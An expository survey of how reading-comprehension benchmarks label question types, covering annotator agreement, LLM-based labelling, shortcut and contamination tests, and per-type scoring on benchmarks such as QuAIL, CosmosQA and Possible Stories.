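If two annotators each call 10 of the same 100 questions causal, and five of their choices overlap, they agree on 90 questions overall but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them called causal. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement expected by chance. If each annotator labelled a random 10% of the questions causal, both would say "causal" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "other" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each annotator had called half the questions causal, chance agreement would be 50%, and the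 same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way but also handles more than two annotators and missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance.

Researchers often describe these numbers with adjectives, which are less dependable. On a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Toward Dialogue Modeling* (2019), a study of questions in conversation, cites the same scale but describes its own agreement of just over 0.6 as "moderate".

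Kappa assumes one label per question, so it doesn't suit schemes that allow several. Suppose one annotator labels "Why did Lena blame the heater?" causal, temporal and coreference, and another labels it causal, coreference and bridge. If only identical sets counted as a match, this would be complete disagreement, although the annotators share two of their three labels. Counting each label separately overstates agreement, because most labels in a long scheme don't apply to a given question and the annotators would agree on almost all of them just by not choosing them.

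F1 avoids both problems. It treats one annotator's labels as correct and scores the other's against them. Here precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67, and labels that neither annotator used don't count. But F1 doesn't correct for chance. In one sample that Schlegel and colleagues labelled, 76% of the items had a label for redundant words. Two annotators who each gave that label to a random 76% of the items would reach an F1 of about 0.76 for that label.

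### How far annotators agree

In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, the first author labelled all 300 items and the second author relabelled a fifth of them. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 0.82, which means they agreed on about 69% of the labels that either of them gave to those items. F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the six datasets, but each of these scores rests on only about ten items if the second author's share was spread evenly.

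The agreement figure of 0.82 covers the whole scheme, including synonyms, grammar and the form of the answer, so agreement on the reasoning labels alone could be higher or lower. MultiRC, the only dataset in which the annotators found causal reasoning, had the second-lowest agreement, at 0.75. Both annotators helped write the scheme, so outsiders working from written guidelines would probably agree less.

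Rogers and colleagues checked QuAIL's labels in another way. Its writers had produced each question to order as one of nine types, so the researchers only had to judge whether it really was of that type. They checked 180 questions from each of two procedures:

| Procedure | Wrong type | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| A program checked crowdworkers' questions for keywords | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Students edited crowdworkers' questions by hand | 11.7% | 11.1% |

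Even after several rounds of training, the students left more questions with the wrong type, though fewer with two right answers or none. The difference in wrong types is only nine questions, which could be due to chance, especially as a third of the errors came from a few texts.

Most of the mislabeled questions were factual ones that their writers had labeled as unanswerable or coreference questions. About a quarter of the "coreference" questions were actually factual. "Who left the greenhouse door open?" would be an example, because the first sentence names Lena. "Who drove into town?" does require coreference, because the reader has to connect "he" with the brother. Both questions fit the type's later name, "character identity".

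Both error rates probably understate how much independent annotators would disagree, because Rogers and colleagues accepted the writer's label for any question that fit two types. Someone who saw only the question would have to guess which type the writer meant.

Annotators also may not agree well on types that are closer to a question's wording. *Toward Dialogue Modeling* sorts questions from English, Spanish and Dutch conversations into types such as yes/no questions, wh-questions and phatic questions, which keep a conversation going rather than ask for information ("You know?"). Many of the disagreements were about phatic questions, which annotators sometimes had to recognise from subtle cues in the context. A question's type also limits the types its answer can have, so annotators who disagreed about a question's type often disagreed about its answer's type too.

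Horbach, Aldabe and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Appropriateness and Pedagogic Usefulness of Reading Comprehension Questions*, suspected that annotators disagree partly because researchers make them judge things that don't apply, such as the ambiguity of a question too garbled to understand. They therefore put the judgements in order. Annotators first decide whether a question is understandable, clear and answerable, and only then which kind of information it needs:

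- information from one place in the text;
- information from several places;
- the text combined with outside knowledge;
- general knowledge alone;
- the reader's own feelings or judgement.

When crowdworkers relabelled the English questions, they agreed much less than annotators with a background in teaching or language processing. Programs had generated 235 of the 299 English questions, so some of the disagreement may come from badly formed questions. The options also overlap. Answering "Why did the seedlings die?" requires information from several sentences and outside knowledge about frost, so a careful annotator could choose either "several places" or "outside knowledge".

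Even experts can disagree about which skill a reading question measures, as J. Charles Alderson, a specialist in language testing, found in studies of human reading tests around 1990. One of these studies, Alderson and Lukmani's *Cognition and reading* (1989), concerned the cognitive levels of test questions, from lower to higher. Test makers still often rely on panels of experts, because it is hard to find out what a question tests in any other convenient way.

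Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, give more precise figures for experts. They took reading items from Chinese school and college exams and split them into single statements that a reader judges against the passage. Three experts, who had tutored students for English exams or written such items, gave each statement two labels. One was for how much evidence it needs: a single sentence, several sentences, or more than the passage provides. The other was for how far its wording is from the evidence, on a five-level scale:

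| Level | Statement about the greenhouse passage |
|---|---|
| Same words, same order | The temperature fell below zero |
| Same words, new order | Lena left the greenhouse door open on Friday evening |
| New words, same order | The temperature dropped below freezing |
| New words, new order | During the night it became colder than freezing |
| Inference | Frost killed the seedlings |

All three experts gave the same pair of labels to 53% of 898 statements, and at least two agreed on 86%. The 53% is what we would expect if each expert independently gave the standard label about 81% of the time. Hwang and colleagues explain some disagreements as oversights, such as a missed paraphrase. Some boundaries between labels are also unclear. For example, "colder than freezing" could be a paraphrase of "below zero", or it could require an inference about the scale on the thermometer.

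### Labelling by language models

Experts are expensive, and language models could make labelling much cheaper.

In *PonsRAG*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 580 questions about novels into character questions, plot questions, and mixed questions that need both. Two human experts independently labelled a sample of 100, and GPT-4o's labels matched their consensus on 88. Chance would have produced about 35 matches, so kappa is 0.81. Seven of the 12 mismatches were between plot and mixed questions, which is unsurprising, since following a complicated plot often requires knowing something about the characters.

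Despite a kappa of 0.81, the experts put seven of the 29 questions that GPT-4o labelled as plot questions under another type. Zhao and colleagues use the labels to compare their own system for answering questions about long stories with a rival, which scores 4 points higher on plot questions in one test set and nearly 8 points lower on mixed ones. If about a quarter of the "plot" questions belong elsewhere, the 4-point lead is weak evidence that the rival is better at plots. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often the two experts agreed before they reached a consensus, so it is unclear whether a third expert would have matched that consensus any better than GPT-4o did.

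Wrong labels tend to make question types look more alike than they are. Suppose a model answers 90% of causal questions and 60% of belief questions correctly, but a tenth of the questions with each label are really of the other type. The measured scores would be 87% and 63%, a gap of 24 points instead of 30.

Hwang and colleagues tested eight models, all released by early 2025, on finer labels. They scored each model by macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones:

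| Label | Experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence, three levels | 87.0 | 74.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Distance in wording, three levels | 84.9 | 82.0 (Mistral-Small 24B) |
| Distance in wording, five levels | 83.0 | 61.3 (GPT-4o) |

The comparison is rough because both columns of scores are somewhat inflated. The answer key comes largely from the experts' own labels, which gives the experts an advantage. The model scores are the best results from several prompting methods, and a tester without an answer key wouldn't know which method to choose.

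The models often answered an item correctly but labelled it wrongly. For example, one passage includes the sentence "She bought a bag of diamonds from Africa", while the statement to be judged has the diamonds as its subject. GPT-4o matched the words correctly but described their order as exactly the same. Models also picked fewer evidence sentences than the experts did. In a dialogue between feelings, GPT-4o used one sentence to identify Sadness as the speaker and the next to find what she said, but then described a single sentence as enough.

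Qwen3-32B scored lower when it reasoned at length before answering. Its score on the three-level wording labels was 69.4 with this mode on and 78.2 with it off, and its scores on the other two tasks were about two to three points lower with it on. A model's account of how it solved an item is therefore a poor source of reasoning labels, at least for models of this generation.

### Agreement on the answer

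Rogers and colleagues also measured how far people agree on QuAIL's answers, which is separate from its type errors. They report Krippendorff's alphas between two volunteers' choices and the writers' answers to 180 questions. In one condition the volunteers saw all nine types mixed together. In the others they saw either text-based and unanswerable questions, or only questions that need world knowledge, which here included causality.

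| Type | All types mixed | Groups separate |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Factual | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Character identity | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Character properties | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Temporal order | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Belief states | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Subsequent state | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Duration | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Unanswerable | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Agreement was 0.60 on all the questions together, 0.78 on the text-based and unanswerable questions, and 0.70 on the world-knowledge questions. If the sample was balanced, each type has only about 20 questions, so small differences between types mean little.

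The largest change is in the unanswerable questions. When all the types were mixed, the volunteers often treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable and refused to guess. Without the world-knowledge questions, "not enough information" meant only that the text didn't contain the answer. The world-knowledge condition replaced that option with "I would rather not guess", which also gave the volunteers a clearer rule. In effect, separating the groups gave the volunteers part of each question's label, where the answer had to come from, which helped them answer as the writers intended.

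Agreement on duration hardly changed, so the volunteers seem to have had different ideas of how long things take, rather than being unsure of the rules. When Rogers and colleagues repeated the mixed condition with reworded questions, agreement was 0.61 overall and again at chance level for duration and unanswerable questions. They conclude that people's world knowledge varies a lot, which is a problem for any test that goes beyond stereotyped situations.

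Agreement on a question's type need not match agreement on its answer. Character identity was one of the types that writers most often got wrong, but the volunteers agreed fairly well on the answers, because a factual "who" question is easy to answer whatever its label. Answers to duration questions were hard to agree on, though the type is easy to recognise.

### Handling disputed types

Giving each question only one label makes the results simple to add up, because each question counts once and the type scores average to the total. But when two labels fit a question, annotators have to choose one, and they won't all choose the same one. "Why was Lena upset?" may be labeled causality in one benchmark and characters in another.

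When two annotators describe a question differently, allowing several labels keeps both descriptions. The disagreement is then about how many labels to give, since one annotator may stop at "causal" while another adds every minor skill involved. In *QuALITY*, the two annotators settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have agreed on different labels.

Merging types can raise scores, but the gain may be larger for models than for people. On the wording labels of Hwang and colleagues, the best model scored about 21 points higher with three levels than with five, while the experts scored only about 2 points higher. Part of the gap may come from the items, because the five-level scale applies only to statements that can be judged from a single sentence. Merged types are also less useful for diagnosis. The mixed type of Zhao and colleagues contains 44% of their questions,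 and a tester couldn't tell from a low score on it whether a system had misunderstood a character or lost track of an event.

QuAIL labels each question with the type its writer intended, which settles borderline cases without a vote. This works only when testers commission the questions, because the intentions behind old exam questions are usually unknown. Someone still has to check that the writers produced the type they intended, and QuAIL's error rates show that they often didn't.

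Another option is to discard the questions annotators disagree on. Hwang and colleagues dropped the 122 statements on which all three experts gave different labels, and settled the labels of the partly disputed ones themselves. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes some of the borderline questions, so the types look more distinct than they are in ordinary reading. A tester could instead keep every annotator's labels and calculate a model's scores by type separately for each annotator. If the model's weakest type changes with the annotator, the apparent weakness may come from the labelling rather than the model.

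## Whether a question needs the reasoning on its label

Annotators may all agree that "Who drove into town?" is a coreference question, because a reader has to connect "he" with Lena's brother. But a model could answer it without considering the pronoun if "her brother" is the right answer to most of the benchmark's questions that offer it as an option. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut because it leads to the right answer without the intended reasoning.

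### What a label assumes

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein argue that shortcuts change what it means for a question to require a skill. Their argument has four premises:

1. A reasoning label describes how a person would answer the question.
2. A model learns any pattern in its training data that predicts the right answers, and some of these patterns have nothing to do with the labelled reasoning.
3. Whether such a pattern exists depends on the rest of the dataset. For example, a coreference question might contain a word that usually goes with the first answer option in other items. A model could then choose the first option without knowing anything about coreference.
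4. Whether a model picks up the pattern can depend on how researchers split the items into training and test sets, on the kind of model, and even on the training run.

They conclude that whether a question requires a skill depends on the whole dataset as well as the question. They extend this to large language models that are given only a few examples of a task before answering. A model may favour the first option because the right answer came first in most of those examples, and its training text is much harder to search for such cues.

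The argument is convincing that a model doesn't need the labelled skill when a shortcut is available, but the model may use the skill anyway. The first premise is also weaker than it seems, because people take shortcuts too. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022), a study of whether models answer for the right reasons, points out that people often skim and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students.

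A label can still describe what a question contains, however a model answers it. "Who drove into town?" contains a pronoun to resolve, so researchers can still use the label to describe what a benchmark covers. The argument is a problem for using labels to diagnose a model's weaknesses, because those diagnoses are only as reliable as the checks for shortcuts, several of which researchers have developed.

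### Removing the passage or the question

In a partial-input test, researchers remove the passage or the question and see how much a model's score falls. Huang and colleagues did this for CosmosQA in 2019 with a BERT model they had trained on the benchmark. *Possible Stories* repeated the test in 2022 with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, on four benchmarks, including RACE, a set of school English exams. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

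| Benchmark | Model | Full item | No passage | No question | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | BERT | 67.1% | 55.9% | 64.5% | 40.3% |
| CosmosQA | DeBERTa | 87.8% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| RACE | DeBERTa | 87.9% | 60.1% | 69.8% | 46.6% |
| QuAIL | DeBERTa | 81.7% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% |
| *Possible Stories* | DeBERTa | 88.5% | 86.4% | 33.4% | 29.1% |

BERT scored less than three points lower on CosmosQA when it wasn't given the question. Huang and colleagues explain that the questions vary little, and many ask what happened before or what happens next, so a model can often guess the question from the passage and the options. A label such as "motivation" or "reaction" describes what the question asks, but BERT could do nearly as well without reading the question.

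DeBERTa lost 28 points on the same benchmark without the question and ended up below BERT. With the question still missing, adding the passage to the options raised DeBERTa's score by only two points, while BERT gained 24. The two studies may have trained their models differently, but the contrast suggests that the parts of an item a model needs depend on more than the question and the dataset. The fourth premise allows for this, although the conclusion mentions only those two factors.

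BERT's 40.3% on the options alone is what a model would get by answering about a fifth of the items correctly and guessing the rest. One cue came from Huang and colleagues' use of "None of the above", which replaced the right answer in 2,369 items that people had found too easy and a wrong answer in roughly 23,000 others. The phrase is therefore right only about 9% of the time it appears. Always rejecting it raises the chance of guessing such an item correctly from 25% to only about 30%, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

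*Possible Stories* looks for those cues by counting words that occur in right answers more often than chance would predict. At the 1% significance level, it found 421 such words in CosmosQA, including "enjoy" and "life", and only 12 in its own options. CosmosQA has over seven times as many training questions, which explains part of the difference because weak associations reach significance more easily in a larger sample. But DeBERTa's 29.1% accuracy when given only the options suggests that the options in *Possible Stories* contain few cues, as its researchers intended when they reused the same endings for several questions.

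DeBERTa lost only 2.1 points on *Possible Stories* without the passage, as did the version that had not trained on the benchmark, so a score of 88.5% is poor evidence that the model understood the story. The loss is small partly because the stories are short, averaging 46 words or parts of words, while the question and its four endings total about 75. *Possible Stories* is still a reasonable test of commonsense, but RACE and QuAIL are better tests of how well models read, since DeBERTa lost 28 and 30 points on them, respectively, without the passage.

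BERT's 64.5% without the question shows that the passage and options contained enough information to answer many items, but not that BERT ignored the question when it had one. Partial-input tests also can't detect shortcuts that combine the passage, question and options, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage sentence closest to the question.

### Options without questions in 2025 and 2026

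Recent models can often choose the right answer from the options alone, although the clearest tests of this use benchmarks without reading passages. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC without seeing the questions. Every model in the study scored well above chance. Letting models reason before answering improved their options-only scores in 15 of 36 comparisons and their scores on full items in most cases.

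On ARC and on MMLU, a set of college-level questions, the models did much better when they saw the question than when they saw only the answer options, so the options alone can't explain their scores with the question included. On graduate-level questions, the gap was small for some models when they did not reason first. The study suggests that these models may have relied on shortcuts even when they saw the question. The questions may also have been too hard to help them much.

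*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no clear benefit from reasoning when the question was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 34.3% of 400 legal items correctly from the options, with or without extended thinking. An instruction to work step by step raised this to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the question present, its accuracy was 73.8% without either change, 78.5% with extended thinking and 80.5% with the step-by-step instruction. The study's explanation is that a model without a question has nothing to reason towards.

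Testers can reduce the influence of the options by hiding them at first. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options, and sometimes with "none of the above" in place of the right answer. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models perform in actual use if the models could reason only before they saw the options. Hiding the options would work for "Why did the seedlings die?", which a reader can answer before seeing them, but not for "Which ending is the most negative?", because there is nothing to reason about until the endings appear.

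### Answers from memory

A model may also answer without the passage because the passage or the question was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. It is an extreme case of the problem that Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein describe, since the pattern that predicts the answer is the item itself.

*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four small open models from the OLMo family on questions from several reading benchmarks without the passages. The models correctly answered 2.4% to 5.8% of the questions in the original SQuAD and 2.8% to 9.3% of those in HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. They could hardly have scored high on either benchmark from memory.

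The rates were much higher on two other benchmarks, but memory is probably not the reason. The models scored 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. The prompt told them to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate, and a model that always gave this reply would get all the unanswerable questions right. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they scored 36% to 61%, and random guessing would get about half right.

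Models many times larger memorize far more, so the low rates don't carry over to the leading systems of 2026. A correct answer without the passage doesn't prove contamination either, because many SQuAD questions are about facts that appear all over the web. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues tried to separate reading from memory when they built QuAIL. They expected the events in the Quora stories and the fiction, which was by little-known writers, to be new to a model, but thought other pages might cover the events in the news texts and some of the blogs. A model that does much better on the news than on the fiction may be relying on what it learned in training. But QuAIL has been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on the whole benchmark.

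### Rewording the question

A model that reasons as the label suggests should do equally well when a question is reworded. The QuAIL researchers tested this on the 556 questions their linguist reworded, using models trained on the original benchmark. BERT's accuracy fell by 39 points on belief states, to 31%, and by 25 points on temporal order, to 24%, which is no better than guessing. It fell by about as much on causal questions as on temporal order. BERT lost between 12 and 18 points on most other types and gained two on the properties of characters. With about 60 questions per type, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

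The linguist did more than paraphrase, using a separate strategy for each type and writing wrong options to attract a model that relied on surface cues. Some of the loss may come from these harder wrong answers. Harder questions can't explain all of it, though, because volunteers agreed with the answer key about as well as before.

TriAN, an older neural network that uses a database of commonsense facts, gained six points on temporal order after the same changes. This suggests that BERT's failure there probably came from cues that BERT in particular had learned. On belief states, BERT lost 39 points and TriAN lost 27. The crude program that chose the option whose words appeared closest to the question's words lost only three points overall and scored 42%, ahead of BERT's 36%.

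Jiang and Zhai ran a current version of this test using puzzles about who stands in front of whom. Rewording the puzzles changed whether GPT-5-mini, running with minimal reasoning, answered correctly in about a third of all the pairs: 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its average rose only from 70.0% to 72.0%, which on its own would suggest that wording made little difference. When the puzzles used "left of" and "right of" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. The better-scoring model therefore depended on the wording, even though any scheme would give both versions the same label.

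Reasoning before answering removed much of the weakness. On the original wording, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% with its reasoning turned off and 97.7% at its low reasoning setting, and it did nearly as well on the reworded version (96.9%). The models whose scores vary widely with the wording are mostly those that answer without reasoning first.

### Words that point to the answer

Individual questions can also contain shortcuts. Schlegel and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a question that asks for the 2010 population of a city identified only as lying 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. One passage places the station 2.1 miles northeast of Smyrna, Georgia, and another gives Smyrna's population at the 2010 census. A reader who follows the question has to identify the city first, so "bridge" is a fair label. But only one sentence in the ten passages contains "2010", and it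 also contains the answer, so a model or a hurried reader can find it without knowing where the station is.

A tester could remove this shortcut by adding a passage with the 2010 population of another city. The reader would then have to use the station to choose between two sentences. The question and its label would stay the same, but answering it would now require the bridge.

To see how common such cues are, Schlegel and colleagues trained a simple program to find the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. Its only inputs were each sentence's position in the passage and four measures of overlap with the question, such as the number of shared words and whether a word from the question appeared in that sentence alone. It reached an F1 of 0.66 on DROP, 0.40 on MultiRC and 0.26 on HotpotQA, based on 50 items per benchmark. These scores don't rank the benchmarks fairly, because the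 task is easier when more of the passage counts as evidence. Even with the right sentences, answering a DROP question may require arithmetic.

Word matching works partly because few passages contain sentences that look relevant but aren't. Schlegel and colleagues wrote an example in which a player scores a 42-yard touchdown and "almost" scores a 50-yard one, and the question asks for the longest touchdown. A reader who overlooks "almost" gives the wrong answer. They found no such modifiers in their samples except negation, which appeared in 2% to 4% of the items from three benchmarks.

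### Removing what a skill needs

In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues took a more systematic approach, altering the text to remove the information a particular skill depends on. If a model still answers correctly, it did not need that skill. To test whether "Did the frost come before Lena found the seedlings?" requires temporal reasoning, a tester could delete "Friday evening", "overnight" and "Saturday morning" and put the sentences in random order. A model that still answers yes is probably relying on what usually happens to plants.

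Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein summarise the finding that systems could do well on benchmarks even after changes that made the items uninterpretable to people. They leave open whether a system should refuse such items, as a person would. The finding is a problem for reasoning labels because nobody can follow a chain of causes through a text that makes no sense. However, it concerns the information a model can do without, and a model that answers correctly from a scrambled passage might still read an intact one more carefully.

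### Checking the steps

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* starts from the reasoning a careful reader should do and looks for signs that a model does it. Under its definition, a system is competent at a task if it gets the answers right, relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and continues to do so on new kinds of items that wouldn't trouble such a person.

The study applies these conditions to coreference and comparison and describes the steps for each. To answer "Which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?", a reader interprets the question, finds the two release dates (2003 and 1932), and picks the smaller. The researchers tested the last step by changing "earlier" to "later", which reverses the answer, much as TORQUE's question writers replaced "after" with "before".

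For coreference, they inserted a sentence that made the pronouns refer to a different person, and left the original answer in the text. In the greenhouse passage, a tester could insert "Their neighbour Tom offered to help" before "He drove into town". The answer to "Who drove into town?" would then be Tom, and a model that had only learned to pick the brother would fail.

The researchers used five models from the BERT family. The table gives F1 scores for the three largest:

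| Model | Coreference, original | Coreference, altered | Comparison, original | Comparison, opposite word | Opposite word not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |

On the original items, the larger models look competent at both coreference and comparison. The altered items show that much of their success at coreference came from something other than that skill. On comparison, they did use the key word, but they did much worse with comparative words that had not appeared in training. They seem to have learned how to respond to particular words, such as "earlier" and "older", rather than how to compare.

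The researchers couldn't identify what the models did instead of resolving pronouns. They wrote a simple rule that picks the sentence most similar to the question and returns a name of the expected kind from it. The best version of the rule reached an F1 of 21.5 on the coreference questions, against 50.9 for the smallest BERT, so even that model used a more effective method.

They also measured which words influenced each answer, and two standard methods gave opposite results. One method hides a word and records how much the model's score for its answer changes. On comparison questions, it found the expected pattern more often in the larger models, in 67.0% of items for RoBERTa-large and 16.3% for the smallest BERT. The other method uses the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, and it found the pattern in 33.8% of items for RoBERTa-large and 86.3% for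 the smallest BERT. Which model seems to read more carefully therefore depends on the method. The results on the altered items are better evidence because they depend only on the models' answers.

### Removing abilities from the model

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) altered the model rather than the questions. They defined ten abilities, including deductive, temporal, and commonsense and causal reasoning, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers matched 92.2% of a sample of these questions to the intended ability. For each ability, the researchers identified the model parameters that mattered most for answering its questions, set the top 1.024% of those in one kind of layer to zero, and ran the modified model on ten well-known benchmarks.

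Their measure, the ability impact score, is the loss in accuracy divided by the original model's lead over guessing. If a model falls from 65% to 61% on four-option questions, the score is (65 − 61) / (65 − 25) = 0.10. A negative score means the model did better without the ability.

The results from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, don't match the benchmarks' usual labels. On LogiQA, which its makers designed to test deduction, removing deductive reasoning had an impact of 0.019, compared with 0.033 for removing either temporal reasoning or commonsense and causal reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing long-term knowledge had a larger impact (0.091) than removing quantitative reasoning (0.060). Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" don't adequately describe what benchmarks measure.

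The conclusion is plausible, but the LogiQA figures are too small to support it. Even if Llama had answered every LogiQA question correctly, an impact of 0.033 would be a loss of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between deductive and temporal reasoning would be about one point. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen parameters might cause changes of that size. Kim and colleagues also report that removing any of three abilities, such as factual knowledge, raised accuracy on LogiQA by one to two points, although their own impact scores imply a rise of less than one point.

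Their figures for GSM8K don't agree with each other either. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.2% when they removed quantitative reasoning, which gives an impact of 0.040 by their formula, not 0.060. The parameters that matter for a set of synthetic questions may also serve other purposes. Zeroing the "temporal" parameters could damage general reading, which would lower accuracy on LogiQA whatever kind of reasoning its passages called for.

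The method scores whole benchmarks, so it can't show whether a particular question needs the reasoning on its label. Researchers could come closer by applying it to a benchmark with labelled questions, such as QuAIL. If removing the "temporal" parameters lowered accuracy much more on the temporal-order questions than on the factual ones, and removing random parameters did not, the label would describe something the model uses.

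## What scores by type show about benchmarks and models

Damaging a model or rewriting its questions takes a lot of work, so most researchers instead use reasoning labels to count how many questions of each type a benchmark contains, or to score a model separately on each type.

### Counting types

For *Possible Stories*, the researchers labelled 70 questions from their own test set, 70 from CosmosQA and 70 from RACE, and marked the ones that need counterfactual reasoning:

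| Benchmark | Counterfactual questions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Possible Stories* | 48 of 70 | 68.6% | 57% to 78% |
| CosmosQA | 3 of 70 | 4.3% | 1.5% to 12% |
| RACE | 2 of 70 | 2.9% | 0.8% to 10% |

The last column gives the range of true shares that fit the sample reasonably well, calculated with a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. *Possible Stories* clearly has a much larger share of these questions than the other two, at least in the broad sense of "counterfactual" that includes any hypothetical condition. The samples are not enough to tell whether CosmosQA has more than RACE, because the difference is a single question. CosmosQA's own share could be as low as one question in 70 or as high as one in eight. Huang and colleagues found 4.4% among 500 CosmosQA questions, which has an interval of about 3% to 7%. They used a different definition, so the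 close match between their figure and the one in the table may be partly luck.

*Possible Stories* also compares hard and easy questions, using the gap between people's accuracy on a question and the average accuracy of five models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. Of the 671 test questions, 64 had a gap of more than 60 points and counted as hard, and 215 had no gap and counted as easy. The researchers labelled 30 of each. Counterfactual reasoning was necessary for 23 of the hard questions and 20 of the easy ones, and the paper mentions this as a sign that questions requiring it are harder.

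A difference of three questions is too small to support that. If the true shares were equal, two samples of 30 would differ by at least three questions nearly half the time. The researchers would have needed about 310 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The test set contains only 64 hard questions, so even labelling all of them would not have shown whether the pattern holds beyond this test set.

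The mix of types also depends on the passages. In their 2022 study, Sugawara and colleagues labelled 70 questions for each combination of seven passage sources and two ways of collecting questions. Exam arguments from *ReClor* and articles from the magazine *Slate* tended to produce questions about logic, while stories tended to produce questions about space and time because they describe characters moving through events. When crowdworkers wrote without restrictions, simple texts for children and school pupils produced more numerical questions. A benchmark maker who wants temporal questions could therefore choose stories as passages and let the writers work without restrictions.

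The collection method also affected which types of questions the workers wrote. To make the questions harder, half of the workers had to write ones that a model called UnifiedQA got wrong, and they earned a bonus if they succeeded within three attempts. These workers wrote more "how many" questions, probably because they learned that the model often made mistakes with numbers, and more generic ones such as "Which of the following is correct?"

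Harder passages did not produce harder questions. Among questions with reliable answers, models trailed people by 21.1 points on children's stories but by only 11.0 on *Slate* articles. The gap was also smaller on texts for graduate school applicants than on texts for school pupils. Difficult prose does not necessarily make a benchmark a demanding test of reasoning.

### QuAIL's scores in 2020

Rogers and colleagues tested seven systems on QuAIL. The table shows four: a program that nearly always picks the longest option, the crude closest-words program, TriAN, and BERT.

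| Type | Longest option | Closest words | TriAN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal order | 36.3% | 42.5% | 55.5% | 52.9% |
| Character identity | 32.3% | 48.3% | 53.1% | 46.2% |
| Factual | 35.9% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Causality | 46.8% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| Subsequent state | 29.5% | 32.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% |
| Duration | 33.6% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 63.8% |
| Character properties | 35.0% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
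| Belief states | 30.9% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| Unanswerable | 12.2% | 23.3% | 65.0% | 54.2% |

Rogers and colleagues expected TriAN to do best on questions that need world knowledge, because it can draw on a database of everyday facts. But it averaged 54.5% on the three text-based types at the top of the table and only 48.4% on the four types from subsequent state to belief states. BERT has no such database, yet it averaged 51.6% on the text-based types and 56.1% on the other four. Rogers and colleagues conclude that BERT's training text was at least as good a source of knowledge as the database.

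The overall scores, 54.7% for TriAN and 55.9% for BERT, do not show this difference. But the evidence that TriAN was better at reading comprehension is weak. It beat BERT by 2.6 points on temporal order and 6.9 on character identity, and the closest-words program beat them both on factual questions. The test set has roughly 250 questions of each type, so every score in the table could be about six points too high or too low by chance. The safer conclusion is that the database did not visibly help TriAN on the questions where it should have.

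Causal questions may look easier than other types in the table partly because of their answer options. The longest-option program, which doesn't read at all, scored 46.8% on causal questions, higher than on any other type, while guessing would give 25%. The right answer to a "why" question was apparently often the longest option, perhaps because an explanation takes more words than a quickly written wrong answer.

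A high score on one type can also come from a bias that lowers scores on every other type. Of the seven systems, the one that scored highest on unanswerable questions, at 65.9%, averaged numerical representations of the words in the text and the question and picked the option with the most similar average. Its overall accuracy was 22.1%, and it scored 5.9% on character identity. It chose "not enough information" most of the time, whether or not the question had an answer. Rogers and colleagues suggest that the average of 350 words is so vague that it resembles that option more than a specific answer.

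BERT scored 63.8% on duration questions, its second-best type, although volunteers often disagreed with the answer key on them. BERT could learn from about a thousand training questions what the question writers considered a normal length of time, while the volunteers had no such training. BERT may have done well by learning the writers' habits, so its score doesn't mean that duration questions are easy.

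### Harder for whom?

*Possible Stories* finds character questions harder and causal ones easier by comparing the mix of types in its hard and easy groups, not accuracy on each type. Suppose that character questions made up 40% of the 64 hard questions and 20% of the 215 easy ones. There would then be about 26 hard character questions and 43 easy ones. Character questions would be "harder" by this measure, yet a character question drawn from the two groups would be more likely to be easy.

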